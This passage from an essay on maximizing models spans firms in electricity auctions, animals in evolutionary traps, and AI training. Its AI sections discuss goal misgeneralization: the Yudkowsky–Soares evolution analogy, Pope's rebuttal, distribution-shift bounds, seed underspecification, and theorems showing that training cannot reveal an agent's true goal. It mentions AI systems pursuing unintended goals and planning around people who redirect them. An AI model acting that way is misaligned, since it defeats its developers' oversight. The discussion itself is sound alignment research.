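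The companies in the learning models also maximize profit, given what they believe. So the results for the middle phase are mainly evidence against the assumption that companies know from the start how rivals and customers will behave. The equilibrium model's good fit in the last phase is weaker evidence than it appears, because Doraszelski and colleagues had no direct data on costs. They estimated costs from the last phase by assuming that companies made no systematic mistakes in it, so the good fit comes partly from that assumption. But the estimates are plausible, averaging £1.40 against the old regulated price of about £1.70. Bids also stayed near equilibrium after mid-2010, when National Grid nearly doubled its purchases of a competing service. Once companies had learned the market, they seem to have adjusted quickly to moderate changes.

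It took about 42 monthly rounds to reach that point, partly because mistakes reduced profits only slightly. Most of the large companies' bids were 15 to 20 percent away from the most profitable bids, but Pakes (2018), in *Firm Learning and Market Equilibrium*, puts the average loss of profit at only 3.5 percent. Selection alone would have been far slower. Suppose one firm bids perfectly and grows by 10 percent a year, while an equally large rival earns 3.5 percent less profit and so grows by 9.65 percent. The better firm's share of their combined size would take nearly 700 years to rise from a half to nine-tenths. The British market converged because people inside the companies watched the results and changed their bids. If the companies had never changed their bids, like Alchian's travelers who never change route, the market would still have been far from equilibrium.

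### Texas companies that stayed far from the best bids

Texas opened a wholesale electricity market in 2001. Companies there sell most of their power by contract in advance and the last few percent through hourly auctions, in which they offer to raise or lower production at various prices. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, had detailed data on each company's generating costs, which the British study lacked, so they could calculate the most profitable bids without assuming that companies had made them. They studied weekday evening auctions until January 2003 and scored 35 companies on a scale where 0 means earning no more than by staying out of the auctions and 100 means earning as much as the best bids would have.

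Reliant, one of the two largest companies, scored 79. No other company scored above 50, and 22 of the 35 scored below 20. Two did worse than they would have done by staying out. The typical mistake was to ask too high a price. Guadalupe Power Partners, for example, could produce extra power for $28 per megawatt-hour, but in one auction it offered none until the price reached $33.

The companies already had the information they needed to bid better. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a simple rule of assuming that rivals would bid as they had three days earlier and choosing the best response. It would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for perfect bids. Most of the Texas companies weren't responding sensibly even to recent bids. In Britain, companies that did respond sensibly to them could still be wrong about the market.

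Scores rose by about 3 points every 100 days. At that pace, a company that started at 15 would need about eight years to reach 100. A later study, *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019), found no substantial learning. In the first half of the market's second year, after bidding in 8,760 hourly auctions, the Texas companies were offering essentially the same amount of capacity as in the first year. Repetition alone therefore can't be enough for companies to learn. Several companies told Hortaçsu and Puller that they did not have the resources to check how well their bids had done.

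The two studies also differ on why the small companies did badly. The earlier one suggests that good bidding was not worth the expense for them, since even a simple trading operation cost about $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. Larger companies did tend to score higher, although two small city utilities, Brownsville and Bryan, came second and third. If expense was the reason, the small companies may have been maximizing profits after all, once the cost of working out a good bid is included. Hortaçsu and colleagues estimate that ideal bidding would have added between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year to each company's profits, which seems more than enough to pay for a trading desk. That estimate is extrapolated from one evening hour to the whole year, so it may be too high.

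Their own explanation is that companies differed in how many steps of reasoning they applied to their rivals. The least sophisticated ignore rivals altogether, the next assume that all rivals are of that kind, and so on. When a nuclear plant closed for two months, companies that the model rated as more sophisticated adjusted to the change in their market position, and the less sophisticated did not. Hortaçsu and colleagues then fitted the model without data from the outage, and it predicted profits during the outage better than a model that assumed each company would make its best response. These companies' past bidding was a better guide to what they would do in new conditions than their best response was.

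Competition did little to remove the weak bidders. By 2005, only one of the companies in the later study had been sold. The auctions were a small part of each company's business, so a company could bid poorly and survive. Hortaçsu and Puller calculate that a company that bid poorly but did everything else perfectly would still have earned 80 percent of its maximum total profit on average.

The cost to the market was larger. Generating the power traded in these auctions cost 27 percent more than it would have with the cheapest available plants. Large companies that raised prices to exploit their market power, as maximizers would, accounted for about a fifth of the extra cost. The rest came from companies whose bids kept their cheap plants idle. Cost data were incomplete, so the calculation covers only some of the days in the sample and the exact shares are uncertain.

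### Which predictions hold, and when

The maximizer model's immediate predictions are most reliable when they concern only the direction of a change and when a tight budget or an obvious incentive drives that change. National Grid did not need to know how power companies made decisions to predict that they would charge more when they could. Even predictions like this can fail in the short run. In the capacity model, for example, firms that price at full cost respond to a slump by cutting output and keeping the price the same.

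Predictions of price levels, or of how much each firm will sell, take longer to come true. In Britain they took three and a half years, in a market where little else was changing. The American market for sulfur dioxide permits had become "reasonably efficient" within four years, according to a 1998 study that Doraszelski and colleagues cite. These are only two cases, and in both markets large companies had a reason to pay attention. These predictions are also of limited use if conditions change again before the market has settled. Lucarelli and Saltzman, who study new health insurance markets in the United States, note that most analyses of such markets assume equilibrium from the day they open.

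The prediction may never come true for some firms, especially when their mistakes cost them little, when nobody examines the results, or when the profitable method has disappeared and nobody reinvents it. Selection can help where mistakes are expensive enough to threaten a firm's survival. Avi Goldfarb and Mo Xiao found in 2011 that when American local telephone markets opened to competition, companies whose managers reasoned more carefully about rivals were more likely to survive. But this kind of selection needs a market that lasts, and bidders in a rare auction have few rounds in which to learn. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) point out that some auctions take place rarely, or soon after a deregulation or a large shock, and conclude that the usual equilibrium analysis does not apply to them.

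## Organisms outside the environment they evolved in

Many biologists use a shortcut much like Friedman's and treat an animal as if it were trying to maximize its *fitness*, roughly the number of offspring that it and its close relatives leave. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch finds this approach in many areas of animal behavior research.

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides raised an objection similar to Winter's in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). They wrote that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce, and it keeps operating in their descendants whether or not it still has that effect. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman salting her eggs. A biologist who treats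 her as a fitness-maximizer will ask how the salt increases her reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt and how it suited the needs of hunter-gatherers who had trouble finding any, a question that has an answer even if the salt now does her no good.

Some of these mechanisms pursue goals, such as keeping warm or protecting an infant. But Tooby and Cosmides were sure that none has the goal of maximizing fitness, and they thought such a goal was probably impossible to build into any computational system. A person who feels cold can do something about it within minutes, but no one deciding what to do can observe how many great-grandchildren will result.

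Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that an organism will behave adaptively today, except by luck, only if it has a mechanism shaped by past selection and present conditions resemble past ones in the respects that the mechanism depends on. Other changes don't matter, so new hotels along a beach won't mislead newly hatched turtles if the hotels' lights stay off.

Even in the past, a trait only had to help on balance, as Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, point out. Suppose a trait brings a benefit b in a fraction p of the situations that an animal's ancestors met, and costs c in the rest. Selection favors it if

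p × b > (1 − p) × c

The relevant value of p comes from the past. If people change the environment so that the trait helps much less often, animals will still have it until selection has had time to change it. Cosmides and Tooby expect organisms to cope best with situations that were common, recurred over a long period of evolution and had large effects on reproduction. Nelson and Winter gave repetition similar importance in their work on firms.

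### Turtles on lit beaches and beetles on bottles

*Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) defines an *evolutionary trap* as a case where people suddenly change an environment and a cue that used to lead animals to good outcomes no longer does.

Sea turtles hatch under the sand, usually come out at night, and must reach the water before predators or dehydration kill them. They find it by sight. *Understanding, Assessing, and Resolving Light-Pollution Problems on Sea Turtle Nesting Beaches* (Witherington, Martin and Trindell, 2014) reviews experiments in which blindfolded hatchlings crawled in circles or stayed where they were. Hatchlings instinctively head toward the brightest direction and away from tall dark shapes. On a natural beach this leads them to the sea, because the open horizon over the water is brighter than the dunes behind. On such a beach,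 a hatchling following this rule behaves just as it would if it knew where the sea was.

Electric lighting broke the connection between brightness and the sea. A lamp behind the beach can be far brighter than the horizon, so hatchlings crawl inland toward it. Their eyes and flippers work as well as ever, and they are still following the rule accurately. McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), in *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, studied 1,048 nests from which hatchlings emerged on the Florida coast between 2018 and 2023. At 377 of them (36 percent), at least five hatchlings left tracks showing that they had gone the wrong way. At those nests, an average of 54 percent of the hatchlings went the wrong way, and fewer than half of those reached the water. The problem was worse on nights with little moonlight, when lamps stand out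 more.

Witherington and colleagues report that hatchlings respond much more strongly to blue light than to red, and Florida's wildlife agency recommends shielded lamps in amber or red. Someone who assumed that hatchlings were trying to reach the sea would not expect a lamp's color to matter. Knowing the rule hatchlings follow helps people predict both what causes the problem and what will fix it.

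Male jewel beetles in Western Australia mistook beer bottles for females. The males fly in search of females, which are larger, golden brown, dimpled and flightless. In 1981, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found a male clinging to a discarded beer bottle, which was also golden brown and had small bumps near its base. They then placed four such bottles on open ground. WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their report that two of the bottles had attracted beetles within half an hour. In total, six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the biologists moved it, even one whose genitals were being bitten by ants. Wine bottles in a different shade of brown attracted no beetles, according to Scientific American's *The beetle and the beer bottle*, so the color was probably part of the cue.

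*This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* (Van Den Berg, 2021) explains that a male beetle apparently mistakes a bottle for a giant female. No real female was ever as large as a bottle, so selection did not favor males with an upper limit on the size of the females they courted. A male without a limit would have courted the same females as a male with one, much as eligible rules lead to the same action at the equilibrium price.

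In the most severe traps, animals prefer the option that is worst for their fitness (Robertson and Blumstein 2019). Assuming that such an animal maximizes fitness would predict its choices less accurately than guessing at random.

### Odd choices in the laboratory

A laboratory is a new environment too, and behavior that looks irrational there may come from a rule that works well in the wild. McNamara and Houston (2009), in *Integrating function and mechanism*, urge biologists to study how such rules evolve instead of expecting the best possible behavior in every situation. Natural environments are too complicated for an animal to have a separate best response to each circumstance, so selection favors fairly simple rules that do well on average. An experimenter can construct a situation in which such a rule does badly.

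In the experiments in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, for example, starlings chose between two options. One gave food less often, but a signal right after the choice told the bird whether food was coming, while the other gave food more often without a signal. The birds had to wait the same time in either case, so the information was useless to them. They still preferred the option with the signal, and got less food as a result.

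In the wild, a bird that can tell its prey has escaped can give up the chase. Suppose finding prey takes 2 seconds and a full chase takes 10. The bird catches one kind of prey only 20 percent of the time, but can tell at once when it is going to fail. It catches a second kind half the time, but has to finish every chase to find out. Attempts on the first kind take an average of 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 seconds, which gives 3 catches a minute. Attempts on the second kind take 12 seconds, which gives 2.5 catches a minute, so the bird should go after the first kind. If an experimenter makes it wait the full 10 seconds every time, the first kind yields only 1 catch a minute while the second still yields 2.5, and a bird that keeps preferring the first kind catches less than it could.

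Biologists can invent a suitable past environment for almost any strange behavior, so an explanation like this needs a test. This one implies that the preference should vanish if the signal comes too late to save any time, and it did when the experimenters gave the signal just before the food was due.

Other behavior that looks irrational may not be a mistake. By economists' standards, it is irrational for a poor third option to change someone's choice between two better ones. Starlings seemed to behave this way, but *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* traces the effect to differences in how well fed the birds were, which arose because they had trained with different sets of options. The effect appeared when those differences were present and disappeared when they were removed.

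### How far good behavior extends

Optimality models often predict behavior well where conditions match the past in the relevant respects. Biologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976) assumes that a foraging animal maximizes its overall rate of food intake, much as textbook economics assumes that a firm maximizes profit. A bird feeding in a bush finds berries more and more slowly. Under the theorem, it should leave when its rate of finding them falls to the average rate for the whole area, including travel time. Tooby and Cosmides accept that real foragers approximately follow the theorem, but add that this fit must itself be explained by whatever mechanism tells the animal when to leave.

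Animals can also choose mates well. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) found that male fruit flies ranked females from different genetic lines consistently, and that their choices gave them more offspring. The choices stayed mostly consistent when the experimenters impaired the flies' sight or their sense of chemical cues. A male that can use several cues is harder to fool than one that relies only on color and a dimpled surface.

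Even a stable environment doesn't guarantee the best behavior or body. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do best because it protects them against the disease, but two copies cause a serious anemia. When two people with one copy have children, about a quarter of those children inherit two. Birch concludes that looking for a universal principle of fitness maximization may be a mistake. He would rather biologists show, for particular traits, that the conditions for maximization held while those traits evolved. Winter wanted something similar from a theory of the firm. In a shorter essay, *Fitness maximization*, Birch argues that optimality models can suggest hypotheses worth testing even without such a principle.

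Learning widens the range of conditions in which an organism copes. Cziko's *Evolution Within the Body* presents learning as an answer to what the psychologist Henry Plotkin called the "uncertain futures problem", which is that selection fits organisms to past environments. The immune system faces the same problem. Early in the twentieth century, Karl Landsteiner showed that the immune system can respond even to artificial substances that no ancestor could have met. It does this by producing a great variety of antibodies, then making more of those that bind to an invader. People can adjust their behavior with less trial and error, because they can try out a plan in their heads first. They live in deserts and on the arctic tundra, and have visited the moon.

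But learning also depends on inherited mechanisms, as Cosmides and Tooby emphasize, including whatever makes some experiences rewarding. A child who learns which shop has the best candy is using a flexible ability to satisfy an inherited taste, and *Evolution of the polycrisis* lists overconsumption of sugar as an evolutionary trap in humans. Learning from a mistake also requires another chance to act, and *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that some traps allow an animal only one response in its lifetime. A hatchling that crawls to a parking lot, for example, rarely gets to try again.

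### The evolution analogy in arguments about AI

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use human evolution to warn about AI. They compare natural selection to the training algorithm, reproduction to the score, and human desires to whatever the AI ends up pursuing. Selection favored people who ate energy-rich food, and a liking for sweetness led hunter-gatherers to such food. Their descendants developed the technology to make new foods, including sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Selection also favored a desire for sex because it led to children, but people invented contraception, which lets them have sex without conceiving.

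Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar result from AI training. It would strengthen drives that produce high scores in training. A far more capable AI, with far more options, would then satisfy those drives in ways its developers did not intend or foresee. They conclude that present methods will not give such an AI the goal its developers wanted.

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, had already answered earlier versions of the argument in essays published in 2022 and 2023. One is titled *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, using Soares's term for a point at which an AI's abilities carry over to new areas and its good behavior does not. Pope's main objection is that evolution changes genomes, while training directly changes the network that produces an AI's behavior. A genome builds a brain that has some built-in rewards, such as the taste of sugar, and learns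 for decades, but the genome does not contain an adult's desires. Pope considers learning within a human lifetime a closer comparison to AI training, and people do tend to like what their brains reward.

He also denies that modern tastes are a case of training in one environment and use in another. People who like ice cream grew up in the modern world, and they like it because they have eaten it and enjoyed it. In machine learning terms, each of them is a new system that learned in a new environment, so they unsurprisingly behave differently from hunter-gatherers, who learned in the old one.

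Pope is right about individual people, but selection acted on genomes. The human genome had succeeded only in places without ice cream, so at that level the conditions did change. His distinction also makes the danger harder to dismiss. If developers stop training an AI before they release it, it meets new conditions with fixed parameters, which puts it closer to the turtle's position than to the ice cream eater's. Turtles and beetles are therefore better examples than humans of what can happen to a finished system under distribution shift. They are poor examples of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear most, since these animals don't plan ways to get past people who try to redirect them.

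The analogy between evolution and AI training is also weak because the two differ in which goals they could produce. If Tooby and Cosmides are right that no computational system could have fitness as its goal, then selection could not have favored humans who wanted it, just as a market cannot select a profit-maximizing firm that doesn't exist. AI developers, however, usually want goals that a system could represent, such as following instructions or telling the truth, and a network trained on human writing has plenty of material from which to learn what those mean. Training could therefore produce the intended goal, though this isn't necessarily likely, since a system can understand a goal without adopting it. Students of evolutionary biology, for example, learn what selection favored in their ancestors, but few try to have as many children as they can.

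Developers can also think ahead. Selection could not prepare turtles for lamps, but a company that expects fog can train its driving program in fog, and can retrain the program after a failure. This works when someone has anticipated the condition or noticed the failure.

The analogy shows that the result Yudkowsky and Soares describe is possible. Selection favored traits for their effect on reproduction and produced intelligent creatures that pursue other things. A system's long record of success by some measure therefore doesn't prove that it is pursuing that measure. But their prediction that training will fail to instill the intended goal needs more support. We can't infer how often a different process will fail from a single evolutionary history, especially since humans may have turned out this way partly because no one could have had the "intended" goal. Pope's objections weaken one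 reason for expecting failure, but they don't show how likely training is to succeed. That depends on how AI training itself works.

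## What good performance in training leaves undetermined

Developers usually check a trained AI system on cases that they left out of training but collected in the same way. A low error rate on those cases is good evidence that the system will do well on more cases of that kind, but weaker evidence about other kinds. Machine learning researchers have tried to work out how much weaker, and their results put Winter's objection into mathematical form. One result goes further than his objection, because it applies even to an agent that really maximizes and understands its training environment perfectly.

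### A bound on errors in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of current users and then goes to a new user, who receives a different mix of messages. If we leave out a term for the limited size of the samples, they proved that

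ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the trained classifier, ε_S(h) is its error rate in the training conditions S, and ε_T(h) is its error rate in the new conditions T. The other two terms need more explanation:

- The *divergence* d(S, T) depends on all the classifiers that the learning method could have produced. Take any two of them and compare how often they disagree in the old conditions with how often they disagree in the new ones. Half the divergence is the largest such difference for any pair.
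- The *best joint error* λ is the lowest total that any single available classifier can achieve when its error rates in the two conditions are added together.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest sum of errors in training and in the new conditions. In the new conditions, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. They disagree there at most ½ d(S, T) more often than they did in training. In training they could disagree only where one of them was wrong, so they disagreed at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding h*'s error in the new conditions to this limit on disagreement gives the bound.

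Suppose the driving program from earlier has to decide at each moment whether to brake, and that it is wrong 2 percent of the time on clear days. A program that brakes for tail lights and one that brakes for a closing gap might disagree at 1 percent of moments on clear days and at 61 percent in heavy fog. Half the divergence is then at least 0.60. If the best available program has a joint error of 0.03, the bound on errors in fog is

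0.02 + 0.60 + 0.03 = 0.65

A guarantee of at most 65 percent errors is useless, because tossing a coin would be wrong only half the time. Even if the program made no errors on clear days, the bound would fall only to 63 percent. Most of the bound comes from the divergence, which is large when rules that agree in training disagree elsewhere, as Nelson and Winter's eligible rules do in a slump.

A program can still work in a new situation when the guarantee is useless, since it may have learned the habit that works in fog. Ben-David and colleagues got a useless guarantee in their own experiments, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. When they trained on reviews of books or DVDs and tested on reviews of clothing, the distance between the two kinds of review was by itself "well above 1/2", which made the bound too large to guarantee anything. The distances were still useful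 for ranking, because classifiers trained on more distant kinds of product made more mistakes.

The divergence can be estimated without correct answers from the new conditions. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training another classifier to tell which kind of product a review was about. The best joint error is harder to estimate because it depends on those answers. They pointed out that anyone with enough correct answers to estimate it would not need the old data. For reviews, they assumed the best joint error was negligible, since words of praise mean much the same whatever the product.

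That assumption can fail even when the new cases look exactly like the old ones. Suppose a new user receives the same mix of email as everyone else but regards newsletters, which make up 30 percent of it, as spam. The divergence is zero, but any filter will misclassify each newsletter for either the old users or the new one, so the best joint error is at least 0.30. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods that concentrate on the divergence, which compares inputs but not correct answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, states the general limit. If nothing constrains the correct answers in some region that training did not cover, two problems can have the same training data but different correct answers in that region, so no method that learns only from the training data can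 guarantee a low error rate on both.

Tighter bounds exist. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, called earlier guarantees "vacuous in practice" and derived a bound that gave informative limits on a wide range of benchmarks. Computing it involves training a second classifier to disagree with the first. It also requires examples from the new conditions, though not the correct answers to them, so a company would need footage of foggy roads before it could use the bound for fog.

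### Training the same system many times

The bound allows two equally good classifiers to behave differently in new conditions, but doesn't show that ordinary training produces such classifiers. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested this on the kinds of systems companies were using at the time. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many systems that do equally well on held-out cases from the training distribution. Such a procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

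Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: β, the rate at which each infectious person passes on the disease while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the first weeks of data determine this difference but not β or D separately. A growth rate of 0.2 a day, for example, fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 equally well. Yet the share of the population that is infectious at the epidemic's peak is 30 percent with the first pair of values and less than 5 percent with the second. More data from the same weeks would not show which pair is right, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

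Nobody can list all the solutions a large neural network could learn. D'Amour and colleagues sampled them by training the same system repeatedly and changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details such as the network's initial settings. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network this way. They also made 30 versions of a larger one, varying only random choices in the last stage of its training. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

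| Test images | 50 standard networks | 30 larger networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Photographs with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard networks scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A network's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on altered ones. Pairs of standard networks also gave different answers for 51 percent of the objects in unusual settings, compared with 25 percent of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. The divergence term measures this kind of increase in disagreement, which here came from changing only the seed.

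The table also shows a larger effect that has little to do with the seed. Pixelation lowered the standard networks' accuracy by 56 points on average, and the networks differed from one another by only a few points. Most of the drop therefore came from something all 50 had in common, and testing any one of them would have revealed the drop. Underspecification matters more when the typical copy performs well enough to use but some copies do not. D'Amour and colleagues consider changing the seed a conservative test because it samples only a few of the possible solutions.

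They found the same pattern in medicine and language. They built 1,000 formulas for predicting pressure inside the eye from genetic data, which differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic markers they used. The formulas did about equally well on British patients, but how a formula ranked on those patients barely predicted how well it would do on others (the correlation was 0.135). They also tested 100 versions of a system that scores how similar two sentences are. All were about equally accurate, but some relied far more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

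More recent results are mixed. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on a speech recognition system trained with six different seeds. The best and worst versions differed by 0.04 percentage points in the share of words they got wrong on recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. By contrast, *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds across thousands of combinations of grammar test and language model training setup, and found that the seed hardly affected most results. The median difference between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences were larger on a few kinds of grammar test, which tended to be ones the models had not learned well.

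*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) may help to explain the mixture. It compares the probabilities that language models with different seeds assign to the next piece of text. Early in training, the models' predictions drew together and then moved apart. The larger models' predictions later drew together again, but the smaller models' never did. Agreement was more reliable for common words than for rare ones, which fits Nelson and Winter's emphasis on repetition.

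Systems trained from different random seeds can behave alike without having learned what their developers intended. All 50 image networks, for example, did badly on pixelated photographs. Disagreement between seeds is more useful, because developers can tell from it that training has not determined the behavior.

### An agent that maximizes and knows its training environment

An image network that fails on pixelated photographs has not learned to recognize them. Someone who sides with Friedman could reply that the problem is poor learning, and that a system that really maximized its objective would be predictable. This is true of the bakery, because its best price follows from its costs and demand.

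Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that the reply does not work in general. They consider an agent with a *world model*, an internal representation that predicts what would follow from different actions. In any situation, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility according to this model, where utility lies between 0 and 1. They attribute the world model to the agent only in Friedman's as-if sense.

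They also assume that the agent is *grounded* in its training environment:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

V stands for all the variables in the environment, including utility. P_d(V) is the actual probability of each combination of values after decision d, and P̂_d(V) is the probability according to the agent's world model. In training, a grounded agent is never wrong about how likely its decisions are to lead to any result. An outside observer knows these probabilities too, perhaps because the agent tried every option before settling on one. The observer also knows what the agent is trying to maximize, but cannot see its world model.

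Bellot and colleagues call the agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. When the agent has only two options, the definitions are equivalent.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients' blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1, and the outcome is good (utility 1) or bad (utility 0). There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe a patient's type. The developers then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The table shows what happens to each type in training and what two different world models predict for patients on the second drug. Each pair lists the outcome of treatment A first.

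| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training (A, B) | With the drug, world model 1 (A, B) | With the drug, world model 2 (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bad, good | bad, good | bad, good |
| 2 | 0 | bad, good | bad, bad | good, bad |
| 3 | 0 | good, bad | bad, good | good, bad |
| 4 | 1 | good, good | good, good | good, good |
| 5 | 0 | bad, bad | bad, good | good, bad |
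| Share of good outcomes | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

Both world models match everything that happens in training, so an AI with either one is grounded and prefers treatment B during training. When the second drug arrives, an AI with world model 1 stays with B and an AI with world model 2 switches to A. Each does what is best according to its own model, and we cannot tell from the training record which model an AI has.

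The observer knows what every grounded world model predicts for patients of types 1 and 4, because their blood pressure was already at level 1 and the drug does not change it. These patients make up 40 percent of the population. B leads to good outcomes for all of them, and A for half of them, or 20 percent of the population. The other 60 percent never had blood pressure at level 1 in training, so a grounded world model can predict any outcome for them.

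Bellot and colleagues measure what is left open with the *preference gap*, the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, according to the agent's world model. For B over A, the gap is lowest if A would work for all of the remaining patients and B for none:

0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

For A over B, it is lowest in the opposite case:

0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

So the AI's preference for B over A lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Without any observations, it could have been anywhere from −1 to 1. The training record has narrowed the range, but it still includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

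Theorem 1 generalizes this calculation. If the agent has no further information about the case before it, the observer can rule out a decision d* when, and only when, some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] − (P_d*(z) E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z)) > 0

Here z is the value that the change imposes, such as blood pressure at level 1. P_d(z) is the share of training cases that had this value anyway after decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The first term is the lowest expected utility that d could have in the new conditions, and the expression in brackets is the highest that d* could have. If the lowest expected utility for d is above the highest for d*, no grounded maximizer will choose d*. When the agent has further information, the full theorem divides each part by the largest share of cases that could look like the present one after the change.

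The condition is easier to meet when training already contained many cases like the new ones. Suppose 90 percent of patients in training had blood pressure at level 1, and that patients who had level 1 and a good outcome made up 80 percent of the population under B but only 20 percent under A. With the second drug, B would have an expected utility of at least 0.8, and A would have at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, even if the other 10 percent of patients all had good outcomes under A. The observer could be sure that the AI would choose B without knowing anything else about its world model.

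Knowledge from outside the training record can have the same effect. In the original example, patients whose blood pressure is at level 1 may differ from the others in ways that affect how the treatments work. If the AI and the observer both knew that the two groups did not differ in this way, they could assume that everyone on the drug would respond as types 1 and 4 do. B works for all patients of those types and A for half, so the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that the range still narrows under a weaker assumption, that the two groups are alike only once some third variable is taken into account.

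Unlike Winter's full-cost firms, the medical AI follows no fixed rule and would adapt at once to any conditions it met. Its choice is unpredictable because it depends on beliefs that training never tested.

Some of the theorem's assumptions make the observer's task easier. Bellot and colleagues estimate that if the AI's beliefs about training could be off by up to 10 percentage points, the two lower limits would fall from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88. They also assume unlimited data and an environment without feedback loops, which excludes markets where firms' reactions to a change alter the change itself.

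The theorem also counts every world model that fits the training record, however contrived, and assigns no probabilities to them. It would include a model in which a treatment works for every patient in one group and for none in another, if it fit the record, even though a doctor might think that absurd. The record rules out only values outside the range from −0.4 to 0.8, and a realistic forecast would also require some judgment about which world models training is likely to produce.

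### Unspecified changes and varied experience

In the medical example, everyone knows exactly what the second drug does. Theorem 3 instead covers an agent that learns only that something about blood pressure will be different. In that case, no observations of any kind would let the observer rule out any decision, and the preference gap could be as low as −1.

For example, a change could reverse everyone's blood pressure, so that patients who had level 0 now have level 1 and vice versa. Training contained no information about how any of them would respond at their new level, so a grounded world model could predict that A will work for everyone and B for no one, or the opposite. The range was narrower with the second drug because it left two of the five types unchanged. An observer who doesn't know which change the AI expects can't count on any type being unaffected.

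Even partial information about a change can narrow the range of preferences the AI might have. Suppose the developers move the AI to older patients, 90 percent of whom have blood pressure at level 1, compared with 40 percent in training. They tell the AI this share but do not know how else these patients differ. For patients at level 1, Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 4 puts the AI's preference for B over A at −0.55 or higher. This lower bound is looser than the −0.4 for the drug, whose effect is fully known, but tighter than −1. The theorem gives no useful upper bound.

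Experience in several environments also narrows the range of possible preference gaps. Suppose the new conditions will fix both blood pressure and diet, and that 30 percent of patients in an ordinary hospital already have the required combination. A grounded world model can predict anything for the other 70 percent. Now suppose the AI has also worked in a hospital where a drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at the required level and 70 percent of patients follow the required diet. If the world model is grounded there too, its predictions are unconstrained for only 30 percent of patients. Without further information about the patients, the range shrinks from a width of 1.4 to 0.6.

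Bellot and colleagues prove that adding such environments never makes the range wider. Each environment gives a lower limit on the preference gap, and the observer can use the highest one. But the extra environment has to share something with the new conditions. A hospital where every patient gets a different meal plan but blood pressure varies as before would help little in predicting what happens when a drug changes blood pressure. Other theorems describe what an agent must have learned if it does well in a wide enough variety of conditions.

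### Goals that training cannot distinguish

The analysis so far assumes that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximize. A developer knows what reward the training process gave, but the system may have acquired a different goal that led to the same reward. For example, the medical AI might care about its own measure of a patient's health instead of the blood test its developers used. Without an assumption about how the two measures are related, the observer again can't rule out any preference gap from −1 to 1.

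Bellot and colleagues work out what happens if the measures are closely related in training. Suppose that whenever the blood test shows a good result, the AI's own measure does so at least 90 percent of the time. The lower limits are then

0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 for B over A

0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82 for A over B

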